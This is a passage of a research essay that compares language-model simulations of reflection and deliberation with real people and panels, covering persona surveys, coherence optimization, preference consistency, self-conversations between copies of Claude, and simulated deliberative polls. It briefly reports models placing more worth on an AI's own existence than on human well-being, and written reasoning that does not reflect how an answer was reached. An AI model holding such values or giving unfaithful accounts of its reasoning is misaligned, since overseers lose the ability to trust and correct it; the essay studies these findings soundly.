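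Gemini's change among Democratic and Republican personas also depended on wording, shrinking from about −1.5 to −0.34 when the questions named the opposing party instead of referring to "those people". Each prompt contained only one question, so the model may not have known who "those people" were. GPT-5.1's personas still became more hostile when the questions named the party, though only by 0.24. The two models again moved in opposite directions on questions about the personas' own party, with GPT-5.1's personas becoming less critical by 1.09 points and Gemini's more critical by 0.42.

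Wali and Tayyab explain the results as "self-sycophancy", meaning that a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. They acknowledge that answers alone can't establish what happens inside a model. The models also had little room to reason, because in the main tests they had to reply with a number at once, and the researchers turned off GPT-5.1's option to reason first. The tests ran in December 2025 and January 2026, and all five models are older than the current frontier models. Claude Opus 5.5, which did well in Park and colleagues' static test, might do better here, but its static result isn't evidence that it would.

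### Which way people would move

The participants in America in One Room also talked with one another and with experts, while in the main tests the models only read the briefings. Meeting opponents in person may have reduced the participants' hostility more than the briefings did. A direction claim therefore has to specify the cause of the change. The panel's results fit "she would be less hostile if she spent a weekend with the other side" better than "she would be less hostile if she knew more about health care policy." When Wali and Tayyab added comments from simulated participants, GPT-5.1's increase in hostility shrank from 0.50 to 0.17, while Gemini overshot by even more.

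Policy questions are probably a better test of the effect of information, because the briefings were about policy. GPT-5.1 did better on them, moving in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47, compared with four of the five questions about the other party. Its average change on policy also differed from people's by only about 0.04 points, although errors in opposite directions could cancel out in that average.

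Individual changes are harder to interpret. On the hostility questions, participants' answers moved by about two points on average, but in both directions, so most of the movement canceled out. Some of it was surely the ordinary inconsistency that Park and colleagues measured over two weeks. An average change can therefore be a reasonable basis for predicting which way the public would move, but it is very weak evidence about how a particular woman's answers would change.

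The five models disagreed about the direction of change after reading the same briefing. This is a reason for researchers not to rely on any one model, and to ask real people the question. Agreement is less informative, since models trained on similar text may share the same mistake.

Even a fairly high success rate at predicting the direction of small changes would not be enough for Railton's hope that many such predictions might add up to a claim about where a fully informed person would end up. Suppose a model predicts the direction of each change correctly three times in four, which is about the highest rate consistent with GPT-5.1's record on policy questions. If the errors are independent, the probability that it gets ten changes in a row right is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent. Researchers could correct the model by surveying people after each change, but only for as many changes as real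 people can go through.

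## Models that reflect alone

Each small change in Railton's chain requires a new fact. Many philosophers also expect an idealized reasoner to improve without new facts, because they think long, undisturbed thought would remove her errors and make her principles and judgments consistent. Kneer and colleagues found that a few extra minutes of thought made almost no difference to people's judgments. A model can keep reasoning for as long as somebody pays for the computing, so researchers can see how its answers change with much more thought.

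### More thinking before an answer

A language model that writes out some reasoning before it answers can use the intermediate results, much as a person uses scratch paper. Researchers call this extra work test-time compute. It has made models much better at mathematics and programming, where answers are usually either right or wrong.

Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, tested whether reflection has a similar effect on models' opinions. They asked ten models questions on 20 topics, including surrogacy, free speech and the regulation of AI. The models answered at once, reasoned before answering, or read their own reasoning and reconsidered. The researchers asked each question five times. On most topics, the answer scale ran from −1 for one side to 1 for the other.

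On average, a model's five answers to the same question agreed less after reflection, whereas they should have agreed more if reflection settled its opinions. Kour and colleagues measure reliability as 1 − d/2, where d is the average distance between repeated answers to the same question, so a score of 1 means identical answers. The average across the ten models fell from 0.92 for immediate answers to 0.90 after reasoning and 0.88 after reconsidering. Nine models became less reliable and one stayed the same. This is probably because each run of reasoning takes a different path, and because reasoning brings out conflicts that a quick answer misses.

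The models' answers on each topic became slightly more consistent with one another after reflection. Consistency, measured as 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's average answers to the questions on a topic, rose from 0.52 to 0.56. But a model that answers "neutral" to everything gets a perfect score on this measure. A model that wavers between the two sides from one run to the next also scores higher, because its averages fall near the middle. Since the answers wavered more after reflection, this small rise is weak evidence that the models' views became more coherent.

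Large changes of opinion between reasoning and reconsidering were rare, ranging from almost none for GPT-4o to 8 percent of answers for a small Llama model. When a model did change its answer substantially, it had often recognized that it should respond as an AI and not as a human. The models in this experiment were not playing a persona. But if a model playing the electrician from Leeds switched to answering as an AI, the new answer would no longer be the electrician's, so it would not show how more thought would affect the electrician's opinion of the tax.

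Kour and colleagues did not ask people the questions, so their results don't show whether people would waver in the same way. They also used fairly old models, which they instructed to reason. Newer models learn to reason at length during training and may behave differently.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that, on questions with right answers, models asked to review their own answers without outside feedback often failed to improve and sometimes got worse. A model that rereads a wrong answer has only the knowledge that produced it, and no new evidence about where the mistake is. By 2025, however, several methods had raised accuracy without outside feedback. One of these is internal coherence maximization, in which a model searches for a set of answers to many questions that predict one another well. This method matched the accuracy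 of training on the correct answers. Comparing answers to different questions evidently helps a model in a way that rereading a single answer does not.

### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work, and they connect the explanation to Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Suppose a model has answered a list of questions with a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. The coherence of the whole set is

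χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …,

where each term uses the probability that the model gives to an answer after seeing the earlier ones. χ is never above zero, and it is closer to zero when the answers make one another likely.

In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70 percent never use it. Half of that 70 percent put mustard on burgers and, independently of that, half put ketchup on fries. A model that answers each question separately will never choose mayonnaise, because mustard and ketchup have 35 percent each. But only 17.5 percent of people combine mustard with ketchup, so the coherence of that pair is log₂ 0.175, or about −2.5. The coherence of mayonnaise on both is log₂ 0.3, or about −1.7, so that pair is more coherent even though each of its answers is less popular individually.

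Qiu and colleagues look for a coherent set of answers by starting with any answers, picking a question at random, having the model answer it again in light of all its other current answers, and repeating. This is close to Rawls's picture of a person who works back and forth until everything fits, except that it treats principles like any other answers.

The link to accuracy comes from a theorem about questions whose answers somebody already knows. Suppose N of the questions, drawn at random from the whole list, have known answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible set of answers satisfies

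|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the known ones| ≤ √((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N).

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, a set of answers with a coherence of −50 has an accuracy on the whole list within 23 percentage points of its accuracy on the known questions. At a coherence of −500, the margin is 71 points, which is nearly useless. The margin is smaller for more coherent sets because there are fewer of them. At most 2⁵⁰ sets can have a coherence of −50 or better, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a thousand known answers by luck.

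Coherence therefore makes success on known questions more informative about unknown ones. But it guarantees nothing when no answers are known, or when the known questions differ systematically from the rest. People who idealize a reasoner are usually in this position. For example, they are confident about what Fred would say if he knew which box held the diamond, but they want to learn how he would write the code of a safe AI, and the diamond question was not drawn at random from a set that includes the code question.

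The definition also assumes that the total does not depend on the order of the questions. This holds exactly for an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Qiu and colleagues treat it as an approximation for language models and leave the size of the error as an open problem. The assumption also failed for the philosophers whose principles depended on which trolley case they read first.

In practice, researchers often optimize coherence without any known answers. Qiu and colleagues explain this by arguing that the model already absorbed many answers in pretraining. They prove that, in a certain worst case, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the correct answers. They warn that the method with the highest guaranteed minimum may not be the best one, and they conjecture that coherence alone can replace checking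 against known answers. A further problem for anyone who wants truth from the procedure is that a pretrained model mostly approximates human writing, which is more often true about arithmetic than about ethics.

Their main experiment concerns arithmetic. A very small Llama model revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems for 40 rounds without feedback, and its average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 percent. Its accuracy also rose from roughly 30 to 40 percent on 200 other problems whose answers it had not revised.

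Most of the improvement came in about the first 20 rounds, and more rounds were not always better. When every new answer depended only on the model's other revised answers, some runs collapsed into a narrow set of responses, so the researchers drew half of the new answers using the original prompt instead. The text also sometimes became unnatural to human readers after many rounds. The researchers suggest stopping early, when accuracy or readability starts to decline. Stopping each run at its best round would give an average accuracy of 45.9 percent, but choosing that round requires knowing the right answers. A person reflecting on an open moral question has no known answers to check against, so she could not tell in this way that she had gone on too long.

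Coherence can also expose errors that are hard to see one at a time. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write two kinds of solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems: honest ones, and wrong ones meant to convince. A tiny model that judged the solutions individually gave higher probabilities to the deceptive ones. When the researchers used the same model to measure how well the solutions in a group predicted one another, the honest ones scored higher. Mathematics is a favorable case for this method because a false step tends to conflict with something nearby.

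### Coherent views that are false or someone else's

A woman might believe that eating beef is fine, that it is wrong to make animals suffer for the pleasure of eating them, and that raising cattle for beef makes them suffer. She can't consistently hold all three beliefs. A model of her could restore consistency by denying that cattle suffer, but its views would be false if cattle do suffer. It could instead drop her objection to animal suffering. That would involve no mistake about cattle, but if she cares more about kindness to animals than about eating beef, the model's views would no longer be hers. Or it could drop the belief that eating beef is fine, as in the example of the trustworthy AI that predicts you would not want to eat cows.

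A person's reflection could end in any of several equilibria. To predict which one she would reach, the model needs information, before the reflection starts, about how firmly she holds each belief. Optimizing for coherence uses the model's probabilities as that information, but they may reflect how common a set of views is. For example, it would switch a woman who puts mustard on her burgers and ketchup on her fries to mayonnaise on both.

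Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent. They reply that pretraining has already made most such theories improbable. They add that people exposed historical errors, such as the defense of slavery, by noticing that they conflicted with other ideas, such as universal human rights. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one equilibrium. Coherence alone is not enough in the slavery example, because a slaveholder could also remove the conflict by denying that rights are universal.

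Philosophers have made similar objections to reflective equilibrium since Rawls proposed it. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) reviews them, including the complaints that the method merely organizes a person's prejudices and that it permits several incompatible results. Defenders of the method answer that a *wide* equilibrium must also fit background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and that these theories need support independent of the moral judgments they are used to test. For instance, a psychological finding about framing can discredit a strong intuition.

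This is a good answer for a person who can read the psychology research. A model reflecting alone gets its judgments, principles and background theories from the same training, so a prejudice common in the training text may have affected all of them. Brophy also points out that when developers train a model against a written constitution, the process revises the model's answers to fit the principles but leaves the principles unchanged. Rawls's method also requires revising principles to fit judgments.

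### How coherent models' preferences are

Current models already have some coherence before anyone optimizes for it, and researchers disagree about how much. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1 percent.

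They also fitted a formula in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ in the reward model described earlier. The formula fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values were ones that nobody would want, such as placing more worth on an AI's own existence than on human well-being. Coherence is no evidence of good character, since a consistent egoist is also free of cycles.

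Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences stay consistent when a statement changes slightly. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one statement, ordered from least to most desirable. The models compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose each version at least as often as the version below it.

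Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 percent of these seven-point curves had no dip. Misunderstanding the ladders does not explain the dips. GPT-5.4 preferred the better of two versions of a statement 99 percent of the time when it saw them side by side, but only 41.3 percent of its curves had no dip when it answered without reasoning.

A dip can amount to the kind of cycle that Mazeika and colleagues rarely found. For example, a model might prefer a town with a good clinic to one with an average clinic, and the average clinic to a new library, but the library to the good clinic. Such cycles are easy to miss in a sample of 500 very different outcomes, where most choices are lopsided, and easier to find among versions that differ by one small step. The ladder test is also strict, because a curve fails if it has even one small dip, and most curves did rise overall. Together,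 the two studies suggest that models rank outcomes roughly but not precisely.

Ajayi and colleagues ran six models both with and without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of curves without a dip and the percentage with a statistically detectable upward trend.

| Model | No dip, without reasoning | No dip, with reasoning | Clear trend, without reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
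| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning reduced dips in five of the six models, and the improvement was large in the GPT-5.4 family. This is the best evidence here that thinking longer makes a model's preferences more orderly. But reasoning also made a clear trend less common in all six. Both can happen because a model that gives the same verdict on all seven versions has a flat curve, with no dips and no trend. Sometimes that is sensible, since the quality of the clinic shouldn't matter if the comparison is with a war. In other cases, reasoning may have led the model to apply a general rule and ignore the details that distinguish the versions. The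 percentages alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that coherence varied by subject. Among models that reasoned, 89 percent of curves about life and species had no dip, compared with 43 percent for religion and 39 percent for personal freedom. The researchers suggest that people disagree more about religion and freedom, so a model's contradictions on those subjects may faithfully reproduce those in its training text. The idea is attractive, but there is little evidence for it so far, because only one of the 100 ladders was about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

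If the idea is right, it creates a problem for anyone who wants a model of a particular person. An accurate model of someone with inconsistent beliefs is inconsistent too, so making it coherent makes it less like that person is now. It may become more like the person would be after reflection, but that depends on whether it gives up the same beliefs the person would, which neither study tested.

### Long conversations between copies

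The exercises described so far are short. In a longer one, the AI company Anthropic had two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk to each other. The results appear in the model's May 2025 system card, which describes how the model was tested. The copies received open-ended instructions, such as being told they had complete freedom. Neither copy had knowledge that the other lacked, so the arrangement is close to one model talking to itself.

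In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and called the result a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends toward from many starting points. Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments, says in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that the conversations differed in flavor but basically all followed the same path.

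In automated tests, another program gave Claude a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13 percent of conversations still reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network on the dark web and ended with Buddhist phrases about a gateless gate.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to an image generator repeatedly copying its own picture. A slight tendency, unnoticeable in one copy, can dominate after many. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a model with a mild inclination toward warmth and wonder continues from a warmer text each time. This resembles the compounding errors of imitation learning, with no demonstrator to correct the drift.

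Later models' conversations with themselves end differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes a repetition of the experiment, which Anthropic reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The blissful ending appeared in 32 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 but had disappeared in models numbered 4.5 and above. Instead, 57 percent of Opus 4.6's conversations and 66 percent of Sonnet 4.6's dwindled to exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55 percent of its conversations ended in a circular discussion of why the copies could not end the conversation.

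Philosophers often hold that if a person would reach the same view by many different routes of reflection, that view seems to be what she really thinks, or perhaps the truth. Nearly all of the two hundred conversations arrived at cosmic unity, but a few versions later the model arrived somewhere else, so the agreement was specific to one model in one setting. Before treating convergence as evidence, researchers should at least check that it holds across different models, instructions and starting points.

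The model's own approval is no better evidence. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, it described the conversations as positive and concluded that they should continue. But the person in Carlsmith's example who was brainwashed into loving paperclips would give an equally favorable report.

The same system card also reports a more hopeful result. When the copies could end the conversation whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks and before any of the spiritual material. Much of the drift therefore happened because the experiment kept going after the copies had nothing left to discuss. These conversations are not a fair test of Christiano's emulated person, who could also stop when she liked and would have a question to answer, notes to consult and companions to argue with.

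Models that reflect alone are a better test of the intuition that a decent and intelligent reasoner will stay on course if given more time. The copies of Claude remained friendly throughout, even when exchanging emoji, so the claim that the reasoner would stay benevolent might hold, but the claim that she would reach an answer would not. An electrician given a century to think about tax policy could likewise drift off the subject and keep his good character, and we still wouldn't know what he thinks of the tax. Thirty turns is roughly an evening's conversation, and people don't usually behave like this in an evening, though nobody knows what they would do in a hundred years without company, sleep or work. A proposal that relies on centuries of reflection has to specify what would bring the reasoner back when she drifts. A program that fails to run can do this for a programmer, but the questions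 that interest idealizers most have no equivalent check.

### Whether written reasoning decides the answer

Even a model that stays on the subject may not reach its conclusion through the reasoning it writes down. When we imagine a woman reflecting on whether to eat beef, we assume that her arguments change her mind. A model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but its internal calculations can reach the answer in a different way.

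In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models became more likely to choose A for the next question, but gave other reasons for the choice. Kour and colleagues found a related mismatch in opinions. When asked directly which side of an issue they favored, models often described themselves as less progressive than their answers to detailed questions were.

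The mismatch also matters to people who monitor AI systems, because reading a model's written reasoning is one way to find out how it reached an answer. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight of AI in general could weaken as models become more capable.

A researcher can test whether an argument mattered by altering a crucial step in the model's reasoning. That step probably decided the answer if the answer changes, and probably didn't if it stays the same. This works for one step at a time and is harder to apply to a long reflection in which many considerations support the same conclusion.

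How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the reflection. If a model writes a good argument that milk would make Lonnie worse, a doctor can check the argument, whether or not it produced the model's advice. People also give sound reasons for conclusions they reached in other ways. But someone who accepts a conclusion because the model thought about it for a long time is trusting the process, and the transcript may not be a record of that process. A thousand pages of careful reflection might only present the answer the model would have given at once. When nobody can independently check the answer to a moral question, long and careful written reflection should add little to our confidence until someone has shown that the reflection affects the answer.

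## Simulated deliberation compared with real panels

Few accounts of idealized reasoning have the person reason alone. In Yudkowsky's version, people have grown up farther together, and Christiano expected his emulated person to begin by creating a community to work with. Other people can supply facts and objections that the reasoner wouldn't think of, and notice when she wanders off the subject. In this ideal, she changes her views because of the reasons they exchange. A language model can play every member of such a group, and researchers have begun to compare these simulated groups with real ones.

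### What discussion does to people

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two large online deliberative polls, about the metaverse and generative AI, to find out whether discussion changes who agrees with whom. Both polls had a comparison group that only took the surveys. For each question, the researchers compared every pair of participants and checked whether the one who gave the higher rating before still did so afterwards:

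τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse it) / all pairs.

If everyone moves by the same amount, τ is 1, however far the average moves. In the first poll, 6,342 people in 32 countries deliberated. The median τ across questions was 0.248 for the deliberators and 0.296 for the comparison group, and it was lower for the deliberators on 69 of the 71 questions. About 62 percent of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with about 65 percent without it. The effect is consistent but small, and most of the reshuffling also happened in the comparison group. Disagreement grew on 39 percent of the questions among the deliberators, but on only 3 percent in the comparison group.

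A third event, with 617 participants from American colleges, had transcripts. Goyal and colleagues used a model to rate how much each statement supported the proposal, on a scale from 0 to 2. When the average statement in a room was one unit more supportive, the room's average opinion moved about 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. The relationship was stronger in rooms where speakers backed their arguments with examples, but the novelty of the arguments made no detectable difference.

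The researchers caution that the briefing materials could have changed people's views before they voiced them. But participants who said nothing about a proposal also shifted in the same direction as their room, by about 1.2 points. The organizers assigned people to rooms at random, so it is hard to see how the briefing alone would produce that shift. Real panels therefore seem to come at least somewhat close to the ideal.

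### Drift toward the model's own view

In early simulations for *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a Republican persona, a Democratic persona and a "default" agent, which was told only that it was American, discuss topics such as gun violence and illegal immigration. The default agent kept its position, and the partisans gradually moved toward that position, even in debates without the default agent. Pairs of Republican personas also became more moderate, whereas like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they deliberate together.

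The researchers then trained a model to hold a different political view without changing the personas' descriptions, and the agents moved toward the new view instead. This is good evidence that the model determined which view the agents moved toward. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that their agents tended to agree on whatever was scientifically accurate, and split into camps only after the researchers prompted them to show confirmation bias. Taubenfeld and colleagues, however, saw the same drift on purely subjective questions, and toward scientifically false views when the model leaned toward them, which makes the 2023 result less encouraging for anyone hoping for a wise reasoner.

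Discussion could magnify a model's leanings if agents copy one another. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows an equation from the physics of magnets to describe this. Each agent's position is +1 or −1, and m is the group's average. In the next round,

m(next) = tanh((Jm + h)/T),

where J is the strength of conformity, h is a preference that all the agents share, T is the randomness of their answers, and tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Suppose the group is evenly split, J is 1 and the shared preference is tiny, with h = 0.05. If T is 2, the group settles with about 52 or 53 percent on the favored side. If T is 0.5, about 98 percent are there after six rounds.

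The equation assumes a very large group, and the change is more gradual in small ones. Still, when ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano discussed investments and randomness was low, a modest initial preference for American shares became a consensus within a round or two.

Agents could also drift without any copying, if each has its own pull toward a position. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) modeled this pull as a hidden belief that does not appear in an agent's first answer. In a medical diagnosis task, adding the hidden belief greatly improved predictions of new discussions between copies of Llama 3.1 70B, but brought no improvement on average for two other models. Researchers need to run the same agents alone to find out how much of a drift comes from copying and how much from the agent itself.

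### Korean personas, in company and alone

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of simulated deliberation with real panels so far. It proposes that agents in a simulation should start with the opinions of the population they represent, and that their views should change because of what other agents say.

They tested the first requirement with 640 fictional Korean profiles, balanced by sex, age, education and region. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, answered as each persona, choosing between two positions on each of eight questions from national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. The share of a demographic group that chose a position differed between personas and people by an average of 29 percentage points. Nearly all the personas preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits,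 compared with 61 percent of people. Only 11 percent of personas preferred tax benefits to cash payments for families, compared with 56 percent of people.

The personas did no better at reproducing differences between groups. When the survey showed one group favoring a position more than another, the personas' answers showed the same order in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10, which is no better than chance. Adding a detailed life story to the demographic facts did not reduce the average gap. The other five models that Jang and colleagues tested differed from the population by an average of 23 to 31 points per question, and none got the direction right in a majority of comparisons. Park and colleagues' simulations were much more accurate, but they drew on two-hour interviews with the people they imitated. The personas' profiles described invented people and contained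 no record of anyone's opinions.

Jang and colleagues had agents discuss questions in groups of six, with three on each side. Each agent spoke once in each of three rounds and could read everything said so far. It answered the original question privately before the discussion and after every round. Between 35 and 50 percent of the agents changed sides, and most of the evenly split groups ended with a clear majority. On six of the seven questions that allowed an evenly split group, it made little difference whether the agents started evenly split or all on one side. Some groups ended with a majority for a position that none of the agents had held at the start.

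The researchers then ran the agents again as "sealed monologues" in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns. Three of the six GPT-6-sol agents favored the first-named position at the start, and the table shows how many favored it at the end.

| Question | After discussion | After monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection or economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
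| Adapting to climate change or changing energy sources | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare or a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits or cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier housing loans or more reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, the average difference between discussion and monologue was within half an agent per room. Other agents still had some influence. For GPT-6-sol, a room's result differed between discussion and monologue by about 0.3 agents more than between two runs of the same monologue. Most of this came from the question about penalties, which had divided the personas most. When the agents answered the question again without speaking, 16 percent of answers changed but the rooms stayed nearly balanced. The agents therefore seem to shift when they produce arguments, with little added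 by hearing those of other agents.

This is a clear failure for anyone who wants to simulate the public. It would matter less for an idealized reasoner, because someone who already knows every argument has nothing to learn from other people. Perhaps a model trained on most of what people have written about energy policy is in a similar position, and changes sides because it works through reasons it already has.

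Another experiment makes this explanation less plausible. When nobody reminded the agents of their original answer, between 40 and 49 percent changed sides, depending on the model. When the first prompt included one line stating which side the agent supported, between 0 and 15 percent did. The reminder contained no reasons, yet it reduced switching about as much as having the agent argue for its side first. In a separate test with GPT-6-sol, no agent left a side it had argued for in its opening turn, but 47 percent did when the researchers removed the agent's own turns from what it could read before the private survey. Reading its own earlier statements evidently affects an agent's answer a great deal, whatever the merits of the arguments.

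This may explain an apparent conflict with Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026). Qian had small committees of models discuss 50 opinion questions and instructed them to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Friendly members reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of their replies, depending on the committee, while hostile members did so in 10 to 19 percent. Yet in more than 92 percent of comparisons, a member's final answer was the same as its first. Members could see everyone's initial answers throughout the debate, which probably kept their answers from changing, as the one-line reminder did for Jang's agents. A small change in the prompt can apparently make simulated citizens look open-minded or stubborn.

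### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the 471 panelists before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day discussion. They also released individual records from the first survey, which let Jang and colleagues build agents based on real respondents.

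They built 498 agents for each of six models. They chose the records to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age, and told each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's arguments, answered again, and then discussed the reactors in groups of six. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favored resuming construction.

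| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

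The panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. Five of the six also started significantly above or below the panel. Information slightly raised the panel's support for resuming and lowered the agents' support in five models. Qwen's support fell 28 points after the agents received the information and another 18 during the discussion. Between the two drops it was within about two points of the panel's, so a policymaker who saw only the figures from that stage might have trusted the model.

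The panel's figures look almost flat because they leave out people who were undecided. The undecided share fell from 35.8 percent before the poll to 3.3 percent at the end. Among all participants, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 percent. Many people formed an opinion, and they split in nearly the same proportions as those who already had one. When the agents could also reserve judgment, between 11 and 67 percent of them did so at first, depending on the model, and between 0 and 27 percent did at the end. None of the models reproduced the panel's final three-way split.

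When two groups of real respondents differed in support by more than five points before receiving information, the models correctly identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. This was far better than the fictional personas did, perhaps because the agents' profiles included the respondent's party. The models still misjudged the level of support within groups by 10 to 32 points on average.

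All six models correctly named the panel's recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, without a persona, but this knowledge did not help the simulations. Giving the reactors a fictional name did not bring any model more than two points closer to the panel. A model can therefore know something about a group of people and still not reflect it when simulating them one by one.

Telling the agents their respondent's actual first answer brought the final results closer, to between 43 and 54 percent in favor, but mostly because the agents took the side they were told. A sizable minority of agents had just given the opposite answer after reading the summaries, and 88 to 100 percent of these, depending on the model, still ended on the side they were told.

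### The same argument from different people

In ideal deliberation, people judge a reason by its quality. Jang and colleagues tested this by giving each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its current position and varying only the label for the argument's source. With GPT-6-sol, 93 percent of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own previous turn, 75 percent when it had no label, 34 percent when it was labeled as an expert's, and 18 percent when it was labeled as another participant's.

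Across the six models, the rate for an agent's own previous turn ranged from 81 to 93 percent. In every model, an argument persuaded fewer agents when it came from a fellow participant than when it had no source. In five of the models, it also persuaded fewer agents when it came from the participant than when it came from the expert.

Part of this may be sensible. An agent that reads its own argument for halting construction can infer that it now favors halting, so its answer may report a change of mind that it thinks has already happened. People also trust experts more than strangers, and nobody has run the same test on the human panel. But an agent that switches because it infers that it has already changed its mind has not been persuaded by the argument. The test also shows why the agents could answer one another at length and still end with the same positions as in their monologues.

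### Why good discussions can score well and change nothing

Political scientists often judge a discussion by its transcript. The Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and others introduced in 2003, rates whether speakers justify their claims, appeal to the common good and respect other people and their arguments. Researchers may also score reciprocity, meaning whether a speaker responds to a specific earlier point. Jang and colleagues had two models from other companies rate the GPT-6-sol discussions on these measures.

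The discussions looked healthy. The reciprocity score, which has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.94 in the third. Agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole discussion, and about three-quarters of them gave reasons for both sides.

The researchers then scored rooms where the prompt had fixed each agent's position, so no agent changed its mind. These rooms scored about as well on justification as rooms where agents moved freely (1.98 compared with 1.94 out of 3) and much higher on respect (1.95 compared with 1.25 out of 2). They scored lower only on the common good. The monologues, which had no other participants, also scored at least as high as the discussions on all three measures.

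Better raters would not remove this problem. Raters score what the agents said, but whether the agents changed their minds because of one another depends on what would have happened if they had not heard one another. Only a second run without the other agents can provide evidence of that. Goyal and colleagues could learn something from similar ratings because they also surveyed the same people before and after deliberation and used differences between rooms.

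The ratings are also rough. Two human annotators agreed only weakly about justification, and GPT-6-sol rated its own discussions far higher than the other two models did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found a related weakness in ratings of summaries of public opinion. Ratings from ready-made model judges correlated only to a limited extent with those from thousands of human annotators.

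### How far the failures generalize

Jang and colleagues turned off the models' option to reason before answering, and several of the six models were small and cheap. Models that reason first might respond more to the content of an argument. The Shin-Kori agents knew only five facts about their respondents. Each agent read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters, then took three short turns in the discussion. The real participants had three days with moderators, expert presentations and time for questions.

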